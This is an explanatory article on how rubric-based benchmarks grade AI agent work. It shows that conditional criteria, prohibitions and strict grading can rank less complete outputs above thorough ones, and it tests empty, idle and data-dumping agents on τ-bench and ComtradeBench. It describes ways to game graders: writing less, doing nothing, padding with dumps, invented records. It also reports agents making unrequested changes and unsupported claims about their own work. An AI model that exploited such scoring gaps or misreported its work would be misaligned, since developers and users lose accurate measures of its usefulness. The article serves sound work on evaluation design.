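# Omission and commission in rubric-graded agent work: when more complete outputs score lower

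## How rubrics grade agent work, and what counts as an omission or a commission

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools like a web browser or file editor, and delivers finished work such as a research report, spreadsheet or program. Such work rarely has one right answer, so researchers often grade it with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another language model checks one at a time. Rubric scores rank models on benchmarks, and developers use them as a reward when training new models. An output can fail some criteria only if it includes a certain thing, so a thorough output can lose marks for details missing from parts that a shorter output leaves out.

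Suppose a company asks two agents to report on the same ten supplier contracts. One agent covers all ten and gives every detail the company needs except the renewal dates of contracts 7 and 9. The other covers only contracts 1 and 2, but in full. One criterion in the rubric requires the report to state the renewal date of every contract it lists. A judge fails the ten-contract report on that criterion after finding no date for contract 7. The two-contract report passes because it gives the dates for both contracts it lists.

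The company learns eight renewal dates from the ten-contract report and two from the other. Both reports lack the dates for contracts 7 and 9, and the two-contract report lacks six more, but only the ten-contract report loses points for missing dates.

### What the judge looks at

Evaluators have to decide what counts as the output before they can say that it left something out. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do professional work, treats the choice of which result to inspect as one of the basic decisions in any evaluation. Among its examples, the benchmark ScienceAgentBench runs the program an agent has written and checks that it executes and meets the task's success criteria. OmegaUse-OfficeVal checks that Office files are valid and editable before scoring their content. On Odysseys, a language model reads the agent's whole trajectory, the log of the steps it took.

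Two benchmarks from the company Surge AI grade different parts of an agent's output. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) sets 130 long tasks from healthcare and finance, and grades the files the agent created or modified, plus its final message when the task calls for a written answer. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) sets 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets and grades only the final message. Suppose an agent writes up all ten contracts in a new spreadsheet but mentions only two of them in its final message. A GDP.xlsx judge would grade a report on two contracts, while a DAYJOB judge would grade all ten write-ups and could find the gaps at contracts 7 and 9.

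### Criteria, verdicts and scores

The idea of a rubric comes from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define one as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". They distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a small yes-or-no question. Benchmarks of agent work mostly use atomic rubrics, and they use many criteria. GDP.xlsx has about 11 per task, while DAYJOB averages 56 in healthcare and 66 in finance.

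Chen and colleagues also say that a rubric's criteria should divide into mutually independent units. The renewal-date criterion does not fit this well, because whether a report can fail it depends on which contracts the report lists, and a sensible rubric probably already scores that under another criterion.

A task from DAYJOB shows what real criteria look like. A fund administrator is about to send a new client its first reports and asks the agent whether anything should stop them going out. The task's 13 files contain a pricing mistake. Someone read a share price in South African cents as rand, which inflates a position of roughly $260,000 a hundredfold, to $26 million. The rubric has 20 criteria. One requires the agent's memo to state that the position is overstated by about $25.7 million, with anything from $25.5 million to $25.9 million acceptable. Another requires it to recommend holding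 the reports until someone corrects the position. A third requires that the memo *not* call another share price wrong, because that price is right and only looks suspicious after a stock split.

The judge then gives a verdict on each criterion. In DAYJOB the judge is also an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8 in the container where the work took place. It receives the request and all the criteria, and it can open any file, run code and read the trajectory. It is instructed to recompute values instead of trusting a formula, and not to accept the agent's closing message as evidence of what a file contains. It marks each criterion as met or not met and gives reasons.

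Some schemes allow a middle verdict. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that research a question on the web, lets the judge mark a criterion as partially satisfied, for half credit. A judge might well use this verdict for a report with eight renewal dates out of ten. Model judges agreed less with human experts on three-level verdicts, with a macro F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.53 to 0.57, compared with 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts.

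Even when a verdict is only yes or no, a judge can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a response. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents judges that overlook a requirement in the rubric or add one that isn't there. In one case, the rubric required output in Chinese, but the judge passed an English response because it matched the language of the user's prompt. A failed criterion is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence of a fault in the work.

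The simplest way to turn verdicts into a score is to take the share of criteria met. GDP.xlsx and DAYJOB compute that share but rank models by strict grading, under which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Other rubrics weight their criteria. In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 web-research tasks that the search company Perplexity built from its users' queries, a criterion can carry a negative weight, so that meeting it lowers the score. Most penalties outside medicine run from 10 to 25 points, but the penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can be 500.

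### Two kinds of failure

The clearest available definition of omission and commission uses negative weights. It comes from *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether research agents improve their reports when told what went wrong. Three models wrote reports on 50 of the DRACO tasks. The researchers graded the reports and gave the pattern of verdicts, along with the judge's short explanation of each failure, to another model, which wrote advice for the next draft. Explanations of quite different failures can look alike, so the researchers added a tag to tell them apart.

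An *omission* is a positive criterion that a report does not meet, and a *commission* is a negative criterion that it does meet. *DRACO* gives "includes relevant statistical evidence" as an example of a positive criterion, so a report with no statistics has an omission. Its example of a negative criterion is "includes unsupported claims", so a report with such claims has a commission. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides rubric items into presence-based items, which reward content, and absence-based items, which penalise errors.

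The rule needs adapting for rubrics without negative weights. DAYJOB's criterion against calling the correct share price wrong begins with "Does not", so a memo that makes this mistake leaves the criterion unmet. Applied literally, the rule would classify the false alarm as an omission, although the memo's fault is something it said.

A bigger difficulty is that a report can fail a positive criterion either by leaving out the value or by giving the wrong one. Sabharwal and colleagues describe a task on the cash flow of the exchange operator CME Group in which both happened. When GPT-4.1 rewrote its report after feedback, it replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note due in 2028 from the debt schedule. Almost all of DRACO's factual criteria are positive (20.1 of 20.5 per task on average), so both faults very probably count as omissions. The researchers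 knew about this difference, which is one reason they passed the judge's explanations along, but their two labels do not record it. Because only 415 of DRACO's 3,934 criteria are negative, a tally of the two labels would show mostly omissions almost regardless of what the agents did.

In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the judge record omissions and errors separately. They tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. For criteria about decisions, evidence and the patient's current state, the judge chooses between met, omission and error, with a partial verdict on some items. With separate labels, they could see that the type of failure varied by task. Wrong decisions predominated when models had to stage the tumour (48.2%), while missing decisions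 were more frequent in the initial work-up (33.4%) and in follow-up after treatment (30.4%).

The terms omission and commission are also used in work without rubrics. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports on their own work with logs of their actions. An omission is a logged action that the report leaves out, and a commission is a claim that the log does not support. The paper puts unsupported claims at 35.3%, and treats this as a lower bound because the model checking the claims tended to judge in the agent's favor. Because the log determines what a report should mention, the measure does not depend on how a criterion is worded.

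Defining omissions and commissions by content is more useful for comparing models. An omission is something the output should contain but does not, and a commission is something it contains but should not, such as a false claim or a forbidden action. By this definition, the missing CME note is an omission and the wrong net income figure is a commission, whether the criterion has positive or negative points.

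### Omissions that depend on what the output includes

Neither definition separates the two renewal dates in the ten-contract report from the eight in the two-contract report. All ten are things a report should contain and does not. What differs is who gets charged, and that turns on the wording of the criterion:

| Criterion | Ten-contract report | Two-contract report |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all ten contracts | Met | Not met |
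| States the renewal dates of all ten contracts | Not met | Not met |
| States the renewal date of every contract it lists | Not met | Met |

Under the middle row, any report that lacks a date has an omission, and the agent cannot avoid it by writing less. Under the bottom row, a missing detail counts as a *conditional omission*, meaning that it counts only because the agent included the item it belongs to. The agent can avoid this omission by finding the missing date or by deleting contracts 7 and 9, though deleting them makes the report worse.

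Under Sabharwal and colleagues' rule, failures in the middle and bottom rows both count as omissions because they are unmet positive criteria. Rewording a criterion can change the label without any change in the work. If the bottom row were written as a negative criterion, "lists a contract without its renewal date", the same gap at contract 7 would meet that criterion and count as a commission.

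The rubric for one public task in GDP.xlsx has a criterion of this kind. The task asks for a table of tenancies whose rent discounts are ending or which have a usable break clause (a right to end the lease early). The criterion covers the tenancies that a response lists, and reads "for each one it includes, it should correctly state its demise" (the premises the lease covers). The judge's instructions are to count this criterion as met if the response lists no correct tenancies.

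In one attempt at this task, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine qualifying tenancies. The demise criterion could therefore test only those six, whereas listing all nine would have given the model three more chances to fail. But the attempt failed another criterion in the same rubric, which requires the full set. Garre and colleagues designed the two criteria to work together. It is unclear whether the penalties balance, because an answer that leaves out three tenancies may fail one criterion or several, and so may an answer that includes them with mistakes.

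The table shows the same problem on a small scale. Each report meets one of the three criteria, so the ten-contract report, with eight correct renewal dates, gets the same score as the two-contract report, with two. If a fourth criterion required the notice period of every contract listed, and the ten-contract report missed one while the two-contract report gave both, the two-contract report would score higher.

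All of that follows from the wording and some counting, and it does not show that anything similar happens in practice. Real models may not differ much in how much they include, and real rubrics may have enough criteria like those in the top two rows to outweigh the rest. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect by holding the quality of the work fixed and varying only how much of it the agent hands in. It is still an open question whether a model that does more of the required work than a weaker model, and does it about as well, can lose enough points to conditional omissions to rank below it.

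## Criteria that only included content can fail

Leaving a contract out of a report makes an agent fail some criteria and keeps it from failing others, depending on how each criterion is worded. Garre and colleagues sorted all 791 criteria in GDP.xlsx by wording and marked the types that a response with no content would meet.

| Form | Criteria | What it requires | Empty response |
|---|---|---|---|
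| Affirmative | 357 | A stated fact or value | Not met |
| Completeness | 97 | Every member of a set | Not met |
| Exclusivity | 72 | Nothing outside the set | Not met |
| Conditional | 124 | Correct details for whatever the response includes | Met |
| Prohibition | 140 | Avoiding a named error | Met, with two exceptions |
| Permissive | 1 | Nothing (the response "may" state something) | Met |

An agent that submits nothing could therefore meet 263 of the 791 criteria, about 33%. This count is based on how the criteria are worded. Garre and colleagues publish no verdicts on blank responses, and a judge might not apply every criterion as written. The share varies a lot between tasks because the conditional criteria appear in only 34 of the 70 rubrics and 18 rubrics have no prohibition.

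### Affirmative and completeness criteria

Nearly half the criteria are affirmative. One public task gives the agent a register of electrical equipment and asks for the location and number of a power cabinet. A criterion requires the response to say that the location appears on Sheet 1. An empty response fails this criterion, and so did an attempt by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which never pointed to Sheet 1 and named the wrong cabinet. The right cabinet's label appears only in a diagram pasted onto that sheet. On this criterion, a wrong answer scores no lower than an empty response.

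A completeness criterion also fails an empty response, but it treats partial answers more harshly because a response fails if it misses even one member of the set. For example, in another public task, a researcher with a clinical data dictionary asks for the form codes, with their values, that capture patients who have arthritis or have not left home in over four weeks. The dictionary has eight codes for housebound patients and two fields for arthritis.

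OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra listed three of the eight housebound codes and both arthritis fields, all with the right values. It met four of the rubric's seven criteria and failed the task. The table below compares that attempt with an invented one, which is identical except that it lists seven of the eight codes plus one that does not belong.

| Criterion (abridged) | Form | GPT 6 Astra: 3 codes, all correct | Invented: 7 correct codes, 1 false |
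|---|---|---|---|
| Only correct housebound codes | Exclusivity | Met | Not met |
| All eight housebound codes | Completeness | Not met | Not met |
| Correct value for all eight | Completeness | Not met | Not met |
| Baseline form has no arthritis field | Affirmative | Not met | Not met |
| Only correct arthritis fields | Exclusivity | Met | Met |
| All arthritis fields | Completeness | Met | Met |
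| Arthritis value for both fields | Affirmative | Met | Met |
| **Criteria met** | | **4 of 7** | **3 of 7** |

The invented response gives the researcher four more of the codes they asked for but scores a point lower. Its false code is a real mistake, and a researcher who would waste a week on the wrong field might agree with the ranking. Still, the rubric gives no credit for the four extra codes. Both completeness criteria about housebound patients fail unless all eight codes are listed, so an agent that goes from three codes to seven gains no points and risks failing the exclusivity criterion.

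This rubric contains no conditional criteria and no prohibitions, so an empty response would score zero. A rubric can therefore give an empty response a low score without rewarding each extra piece of correct work.

### Exclusivity criteria

The exclusivity row in the first table is debatable. One public criterion requires a response to include only the correct tenancies in a certain column, and Garre and colleagues do not list this form among those that an empty response meets. Presumably they read it as requiring at least some correct tenancies. Read literally, though, a blank column meets the criterion because it contains no incorrect tenancies. Precision, the usual measure, does not settle the question, because it is the number of correct items listed divided by the number of items listed, which is zero divided by zero for an empty response.

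If a judge read every criterion literally, an empty response would meet 335 of the 791 criteria, or 42%. The choice of reading matters less once the response has content. An agent that gives one correct item from each set, with the right details and no named errors, meets every exclusivity criterion on either reading. Each item it adds after that increases the risk of including one that does not belong.

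The rubrics in GDP.xlsx also penalize omission. In 39 tasks, the rubric contains both a completeness criterion and an exclusivity criterion, so an agent that stops at one safe item fails for the items it left out. Affirmative and completeness criteria make up 57% of the total, so an agent that wrote very little would lose most of the available credit. Any advantage from writing less probably appears only when comparing answers that both do a fair amount of the work.

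### Prohibitions

A prohibition names an error that the rubric's author expects. In GDP.xlsx, one forbids giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars. Others forbid counting a lease break whose notice deadline has passed, or confirming a figure that the workbook contradicts. An agent that gives no amounts cannot fail the first of these.

*RuACT* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, instructs its judge to credit the sample response "Apples are red" for not mentioning strawberries. An agent could meet any number of criteria that only rule out content by writing about something else.

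A response can fail some prohibitions by leaving something out. Two of the 140 in GDP.xlsx also demand an action, so an empty response fails them. The judge's prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) defines a pitfall as "a mistake or omission" that a good response should avoid, and tells the judge to record one when the response leaves out something the pitfall requires. A criterion like "does not warn the patient about side effects" would be a prohibition in form, but an agent would have to write the warning to avoid the pitfall.

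Researchers also differ on whether an agent earns points for avoiding an error. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* records an avoided pitfall as a 1, the same as a satisfied positive criterion. *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of rubrics, gives pitfall criteria negative points, as DRACO does, so an agent loses points for committing the error but gains none for avoiding it.

Suppose a rubric has three affirmative criteria and one prohibition, each worth a point. If avoiding the error earns a point, an empty response gets 1, a full answer containing the error gets 3, and a full answer without it gets 4. If committing the error loses a point instead, the same responses get 0, 2 and 3. The penalty removes the credit for doing nothing, but the gaps between the scores are unchanged, so including more is no safer. Two answers to the same task will rank in the same order under both schemes,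 unless the scorer rounds negative totals up to zero.

### Conditional criteria and the rent forecast

Conditional criteria create the conditional omissions described earlier, and they make up 16% of the GDP.xlsx total. The clearest public example is the rent task's demise criterion, which concerns the premises each lease covers. A response can fail this criterion only if it lists a correct tenancy. A conditional criterion is *triggered* once the response meets its condition, and a prohibition is triggered once the response includes material where the named error could occur.

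The agent has to get the demise right for every correct tenancy it lists, and a single error fails the criterion. If its errors are independent, an agent that gets each demise right 95% of the time would meet the criterion about 74% of the time with six correct tenancies and 63% with nine. The criterion also exempts tenancies that should not be in the table, so a response that listed only wrong tenancies would meet it and fail other criteria.

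Muse Spark 1.3 found the six tenancies whose discounts were ending, and it gave every estimated rental value in dollars. The three it missed qualify only because the tenant can end the lease early. They appear on a separate tab, and a filter hides one of them. An agent has to join records across tabs to add these three, so it would probably get their details wrong more often than those of the six easy ones. If so, the independent 95% in the example above understates the risk of going from six tenancies to nine.

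The completeness criterion only partly offsets the incentive to leave tenancies out. A response with one tenancy and the right demise meets the demise criterion and the one allowing no tenancies beyond the nine, and fails only the one requiring all nine. A response with six tenancies and six right demises also meets two of the three, as does one that lists all nine but gets one demise wrong. Only a response with all nine tenancies and the right demise for each does better. On these three criteria, an agent that doubts it can get everything right has no reason to go beyond the first tenancy.

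The data-dictionary rubric instead requires the correct value for *all* the housebound codes, so GPT 6 Astra failed that criterion although every value it gave was right. If the criterion had covered only the codes the response listed, like the demise criterion, the same attempt would have met five of seven criteria. Both wordings are defensible, but requiring all the codes penalizes omissions twice, while checking only the listed codes gives full marks for the details of a list that is mostly missing.

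### How strict grading blocks the empty response

GDP.xlsx ranks models by strict grading, so the 33% does not count toward a model's rank. Every rubric in the benchmark has at least one affirmative or completeness criterion. An empty response fails that criterion and therefore passes no task, however many prohibitions it meets.

This matters because the harness grades some attempts as empty responses. It does so when an agent reaches the limit of 200 turns or a detector stops it for being stuck. Attempts that run out of their 60 minutes do not count. Under a score based on the share of criteria met, an agent that got stuck on a task with many prohibitions could earn a good deal of credit for an empty response.

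*RuACT* uses a separate rule to block the empty response. If its system cannot extract a usable final answer, it records every criterion as not met. This rule blocks a blank response but not a single irrelevant sentence like the one about apples. A required affirmative criterion with strict grading blocks both.

A rubric without either safeguard can give substantial credit to empty or invented data. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the scorer of their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download trade records through an unreliable interface and submit a clean set. The scorer is a program that applies a 100-point rubric, with separate marks for criteria such as correctness, completeness and robustness. They submitted a data file with no records, along with well-formed metadata and a tidy log, and it scored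 0.648 out of 1. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, because the program checked the number of records against the agent's own stated count and never against the true records.

Most of that credit came from the paperwork around the missing data, so the case differs from an unanswered conditional criterion. It is still the more direct evidence, because the researchers ran the scorer and measured the result. They then replaced the rubric with a comparison against the true records, and made the models handle errors and duplicates that a fixed program had handled for them. After these changes, the scores of eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged from 0.000 to 0.974.

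Strict grading can give a useful response the same score as an empty one. GPT 6 Astra got three codes right and Muse Spark got six tenancies right, but both scored zero. Across 20 model configurations with five attempts per task, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 38.3%, and the median was 19.3%. These rates do not measure how much of the work the failed attempts completed.

For GDP.pdf, a sister benchmark about PDF documents, Surge AI publishes the average share of criteria met beside the strict score. GPT-5.5 passed 25% of tasks and met 76.76% of criteria on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed fewer tasks (23%) but met slightly more criteria (76.94%). The lowest-scoring model, Amazon's Nova 2 Pro, passed 2% and met 40.03%. That 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what an empty response would score. If an empty response would meet a third of the criteria, as it does in GDP.xlsx,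 40% is a very poor result, but if it would meet none, the model did a fair amount of the work.

GDP.xlsx does not document a case in which a thorough answer scored lower than a less thorough one. Garre and colleagues describe four failed attempts, two of which failed on completeness criteria. In the third, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong cabinet. In the fourth, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products when only one was cleared, and said the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, although one of its tabs did. All four agents missed evidence in the file. The paper does not attribute any of the failures to a detail missing from something the agent chose to add, but four attempts picked to illustrate retrieval failures are weak evidence of how often that happens.

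### The agent that did nothing

The best-known measurement of credit for an empty response comes from τ-bench, a benchmark released in 2024 that uses no rubric. An agent acts as a customer service representative for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and can change bookings or orders in a database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk by one of these researchers (Kang, 2025), the do-nothing agent also beat OpenAI's o3-mini.

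The scores come from two checks. The database must end in the correct state, and the agent's messages must contain certain text if the task specifies any. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the correct final state is the original one. Many of these tasks also require no text. In rubric terms, they have a prohibition (do not change the booking) but no affirmative criterion, such as looking up the ticket or explaining the refusal, so an agent that does nothing always passes.

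Zhu and colleagues also built an agent that printed all the data it could access. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, slightly more than the idle agent. The extra passes came from tasks where the required text was a simple string such as "4", which is bound to appear in a complete dump. The checks had no equivalent of an exclusivity criterion for the agent's messages, so irrelevant text didn't lower the score.

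Idle agents have another advantage on τ-bench, which also measures the chance that an agent passes the same task several times in a row. Real agents score lower as the number of repetitions rises, because they succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The idle agent's score stays at 38% for any number of repetitions.

*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, shows the effect on rankings. It lists 26 combinations of model and agent software, with scores from 10% to 56%. An idle agent with the 38% that Zhu and colleagues measured would come fourteenth, ahead of thirteen entries, including one of the two for GPT-5, at 30%. Some of these margins are thin, since the benchmark has only 50 tasks and each entry rests on a single run. The three entries at 36% are one task short of the idle agent. But nobody would choose the idle agent over GPT-5, so the 30% score doesn't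 measure how useful that GPT-5 agent is.

Tasks with forbidden requests are weak when the prohibition is the entire test, but the prohibition is still worth testing. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and recorded every change they made to the database. Without added safeguards, the agents made a change when the task called for none in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. Checking for forbidden changes therefore catches a common and potentially expensive mistake, and does so more reliably than a judge reading the conversation. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample, and the main model judge passed at least 10 of those episodes.

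The benchmark's maintainers have made many fixes, though mostly for other problems. Some came with τ²-bench in June 2025, a month before Zhu and colleagues published their audit. Sierra's account of τ²-bench, *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, describes a review of the simulated customers that led to fixes for problems like conversations that ended too early. In March 2026, the maintainers released version 1.0.0 of the framework under the name τ³-bench. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in that release. The fixes it examines changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions, but not the airline's policy. The maintainers now mark the original repository as outdated, according to *τ-bench*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru.

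*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring rules before and after the March release. In retail, 112 tasks now combine the database check with statements about the conversation that a language model judges, but only 40 of those tasks have statements to judge. A statement that requires the agent to tell the customer something is an affirmative criterion, so an idle agent should fail it. The airline tasks, where the problem was much larger, still use the same two checks.

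Princeton instead made a smaller set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, with 26 of the original 50 tasks. Its stated reasons for dropping the others include wrong answer keys, answer keys that contradict the policy and vague task descriptions, but not that an agent could pass a task by doing nothing.

So an agent that does nothing can very probably still pass any airline task that specifies no text and whose correct final state is the same as its initial state. It is unclear how many such tasks remain, since the March release changed some expected actions and no one appears to have published an idle agent's score on the current version. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting that score, and running an agent that returns immediately takes almost no compute.

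## How the scoring rule turns extra checks into a lower score

An agent that does nothing can outscore working agents only on a test that requires very little. In most comparisons, each agent does a good part of the work, and whether the more thorough one can score lower depends on how the scorer combines the verdicts. Algebra gives the conditions under which it can, and measured error rates show how far some real benchmarks are from meeting them.

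### When more coverage lowers a score

Let A be the total weight of a rubric's affirmative criteria, C the weight of its conditional criteria and P the weight of its prohibitions. Suppose an agent attempts a share c of the required work and, on that work, meets a share q of the affirmative criteria, r of the conditional criteria and s of the prohibitions.

The agent earns affirmative points only for work it attempts and gets right, so it can expect Acq of them. It meets conditional criteria in two ways. The share 1 − c that it never triggers counts as met, and it meets a share r of those it does trigger, which gives C(1 − c + cr). Prohibitions work the same way. The expected score is

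```
[Acq + C(1 − c + cr) + P(1 − c + cs)] / (A + C + P)
```

Going from no coverage to full coverage gains the agent Aq points on affirmative criteria. It loses C(1 − r) + P(1 − s) points through mistakes on criteria that an empty response would have met. More coverage therefore lowers the score only if

```
Aq < C(1 − r) + P(1 − s)
```

Suppose a rubric has 50 points for affirmative criteria, 30 for conditional criteria and 20 for prohibitions. An agent succeeds on 80% of the affirmative criteria it attempts, 70% of the conditional criteria and 90% of the prohibitions. An empty response scores 50, half coverage scores 64.5 and full coverage scores 79. Compared with an empty response, full coverage gains 40 points on affirmative criteria and loses 11 on conditional criteria and prohibitions. Extra coverage would lower the score only if the agent failed more than 80% of the conditional criteria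 and prohibitions it triggered.

The score changes linearly with coverage, so covering more lowers an agent's score only if its full answer would score less than a blank page. By the counts that Garre and colleagues give for GDP.xlsx, a blank page would meet about a third of all criteria. An agent whose complete answers would meet half of them therefore gains, on average, from covering more. Individual rubrics vary, and a blank page could score much higher on one with few affirmative criteria.

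A second benchmark, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), has enough published detail for a closer check. Models read a packet of documents about a fictional military crisis and write a planning brief. Experts wrote 1,257 rubric items for the ten crises. A brief gains 9, 5 or 2 points for each required determination it makes, and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The condition is the same whether a brief loses points for making a mistake or earns them for avoiding it.

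The weights add up to 7,196 positive points and 1,085 points of possible penalties. Even a model that made every listed wrong move would gain from more coverage if it met over 15% of the positive items it attempted. The twenty models in the study made roughly 27% of the wrong moves, which lowers the break-even rate to about 4%. The weakest model met 32% of all positive items, far above that rate, so on these pooled figures more coverage raises the score.

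### Uneven work

The formula assumes linear coverage, where every part of the work carries the same share of each kind of point. A completeness criterion breaks this assumption because the agent earns no points for it until it has every member of the set. A single conditional criterion that applies to everything the agent lists, like the one on lease premises in the rent task, also breaks it, because one error fails the whole criterion. An agent that lists only two tenancies, with a 10% chance of error on each, would meet that criterion 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the agent that lists nine tenancies with a 5% chance of error on each. After the first error, though, listing more items can't lower the score on that criterion any further.

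The formula also assumes constant success rates. In practice an agent probably does the easy parts first, so its average over the whole answer is a poor guide to whether the next part is worth adding. The condition still works if q, r and s describe that next part alone. An agent can then raise its score with most of the items it covers and lower it with the last few.

*MA-Bench* gives mixed evidence on how quickly the rates fall. Models met 58% of the positive items that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer. But they made fewer of the listed mistakes on inferred material (21%) than on stated material (35%), which may be partly because models that didn't attempt an inference couldn't get it wrong.

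### A stronger model with a lower score

Suppose one model covers more than another and is at least as accurate on every type of criterion. Under the linear formula, this stronger model earns at least as many points per unit of coverage as the weaker one. If that number is positive, the stronger model scores higher. It can rank lower only if its answer at full coverage would score less than a blank page.

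A rubric with no affirmative criteria always meets this condition. Suppose the company with the supplier contracts now has 100 of them, and its rubric consists of 100 conditional checks. Each check requires one contract's renewal date if the report lists that contract.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts listed | 90 | 20 |
| Listed without a renewal date | 9 | 6 |
| Listed with a renewal date | 81 | 14 |
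| Checks never triggered | 10 | 80 |
| **Score out of 100** | **91** | **94** |

The stronger model gives the company 81 complete entries and the weaker model gives it 14, yet the weaker model scores three points higher. The weaker model makes mistakes on 30% of the contracts it lists, compared with 10% for the stronger model, but the stronger model lists four and a half times as many contracts and so makes more mistakes in total.

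A small reward for coverage puts the stronger model back ahead. If the rubric awards extra points in proportion to the contracts listed, the stronger model earns 90% of them and the weaker model 20%. The two models tie when coverage is worth about 4.3 points. At 5 points, the stronger model scores 95.5 out of 105 and the weaker model 95. In this example, the weaker model scores higher only if coverage makes up less than about 4% of the rubric's weight.

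How the rubric awards those points matters as much as how many it awards. If it gives all 5 for listing every contract and none otherwise, neither model earns any, and the scores stay at 91 and 94.

Even with 5 points awarded in proportion to coverage, the stronger model could raise its score by listing fewer contracts. Each contract it lists earns 0.05 points but loses an average of 0.1 points for missing dates. If it listed only 20 contracts at its usual accuracy, it would score about 99 out of 105. Coverage has to be worth 10 points before the model stops gaining from leaving contracts out. For a developer who uses the score as a training reward, that threshold matters more than the one that corrects the ranking.

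Whole rubrics rarely give so little credit for coverage, but parts of them do. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on 1,536 medical items and reported a separate score for avoiding critical errors. This score is one minus the share of penalty points a model triggered, and models averaged 0.955 on the 365 cases built from real laboratory reports. A model that writes less has fewer chances to alter a lab value or misuse a threshold. An empty answer would still commit some of the listed errors, such as skipping a required calculation, but a ranking on this score alone would probably favor short answers.

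*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, also reports scores by category and adjusts them so that avoided errors earn credit. A category with heavy penalties and few positive points would closely resemble the contracts example.

### When one error cancels the whole answer

Zhao and colleagues also use critical errors as a gate, so a single one reduces the whole item's score to zero. This seems likely to lower the scores of long answers, since each added statement could contain a critical error.

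Suppose an answer's points grow in proportion to its coverage, each added part carries the same small, independent risk of a critical error, and one critical error forfeits all the points. Adding parts then raises the expected score until the answer contains about one critical error on average. Beyond that, adding more lowers the expected score because the added risk of losing everything outweighs the extra points.

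The models in the study were far from that limit. The laboratory cases have about two critical-error criteria each, and models incurred 4.5% of the available penalty points, so answers contained roughly 0.09 critical errors on average. On that estimate, longer answers should have scored higher despite the gate.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 cases. Scores rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. The prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so this increase is not the effect of length alone. Still, the result shows that thorough answers don't necessarily score lower, even under a severe penalty.

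### When every criterion must be met

Under strict grading, an output passes only if it meets every criterion. If an agent triggers n checks and has an independent chance e of failing each, it passes them all with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A model that triggers 20 checks with a 3% error rate passes 54% of the time, while one that triggers 5 checks with a 10% error rate passes 59% of the time. The first model passes less often, despite having less than a third of the error rate per check, because it faces four times as many checks.

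This reversal can happen only if the 15 extra checks concern work that the rubric does not require. If the rubric does require it, the weaker model fails the criteria for the missing work and passes 0% of the time. Under strict grading, omitting required work therefore guarantees failure, while adding optional work can lower the score but can't raise it, because the addition triggers more checks and earns no credit.

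Suppose a model gets the required part of a task right 80% of the time, then adds an optional section that triggers five more checks, each of which it fails 3% of the time. Its pass rate falls to 69%. A weaker model that gets the required part right 70% of the time and stops there would rank above it. Whether the ranking is fair depends on how much a mistake in the optional section would hurt the user.

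People usually defend strict grading by saying that every criterion matters. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark with 480 tasks, counts only outputs that meet all criteria because "the criteria are all must-haves". That is a good reason when each criterion covers something the user needs, but a weaker one when a conditional criterion covers optional content, since a response that omits the content also meets the criterion.

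Some strict rubrics deliberately penalize unrequested work. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long policy documents, 232 of the 824 criteria forbid wrong outcomes. Some count the entries in mailboxes, calendars and logs to confirm that the agent changed nothing outside the task. An agent that sends an extra email, however helpful, can fail the whole task. An employer may well want acts of commission like this penalized.

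Other strict rubrics reward fuller answers. *ShellBench* (2026) passes an agent only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion. Its criteria include 87 that require the answer to name the files the agent used, so an agent that leaves out its sources fails.

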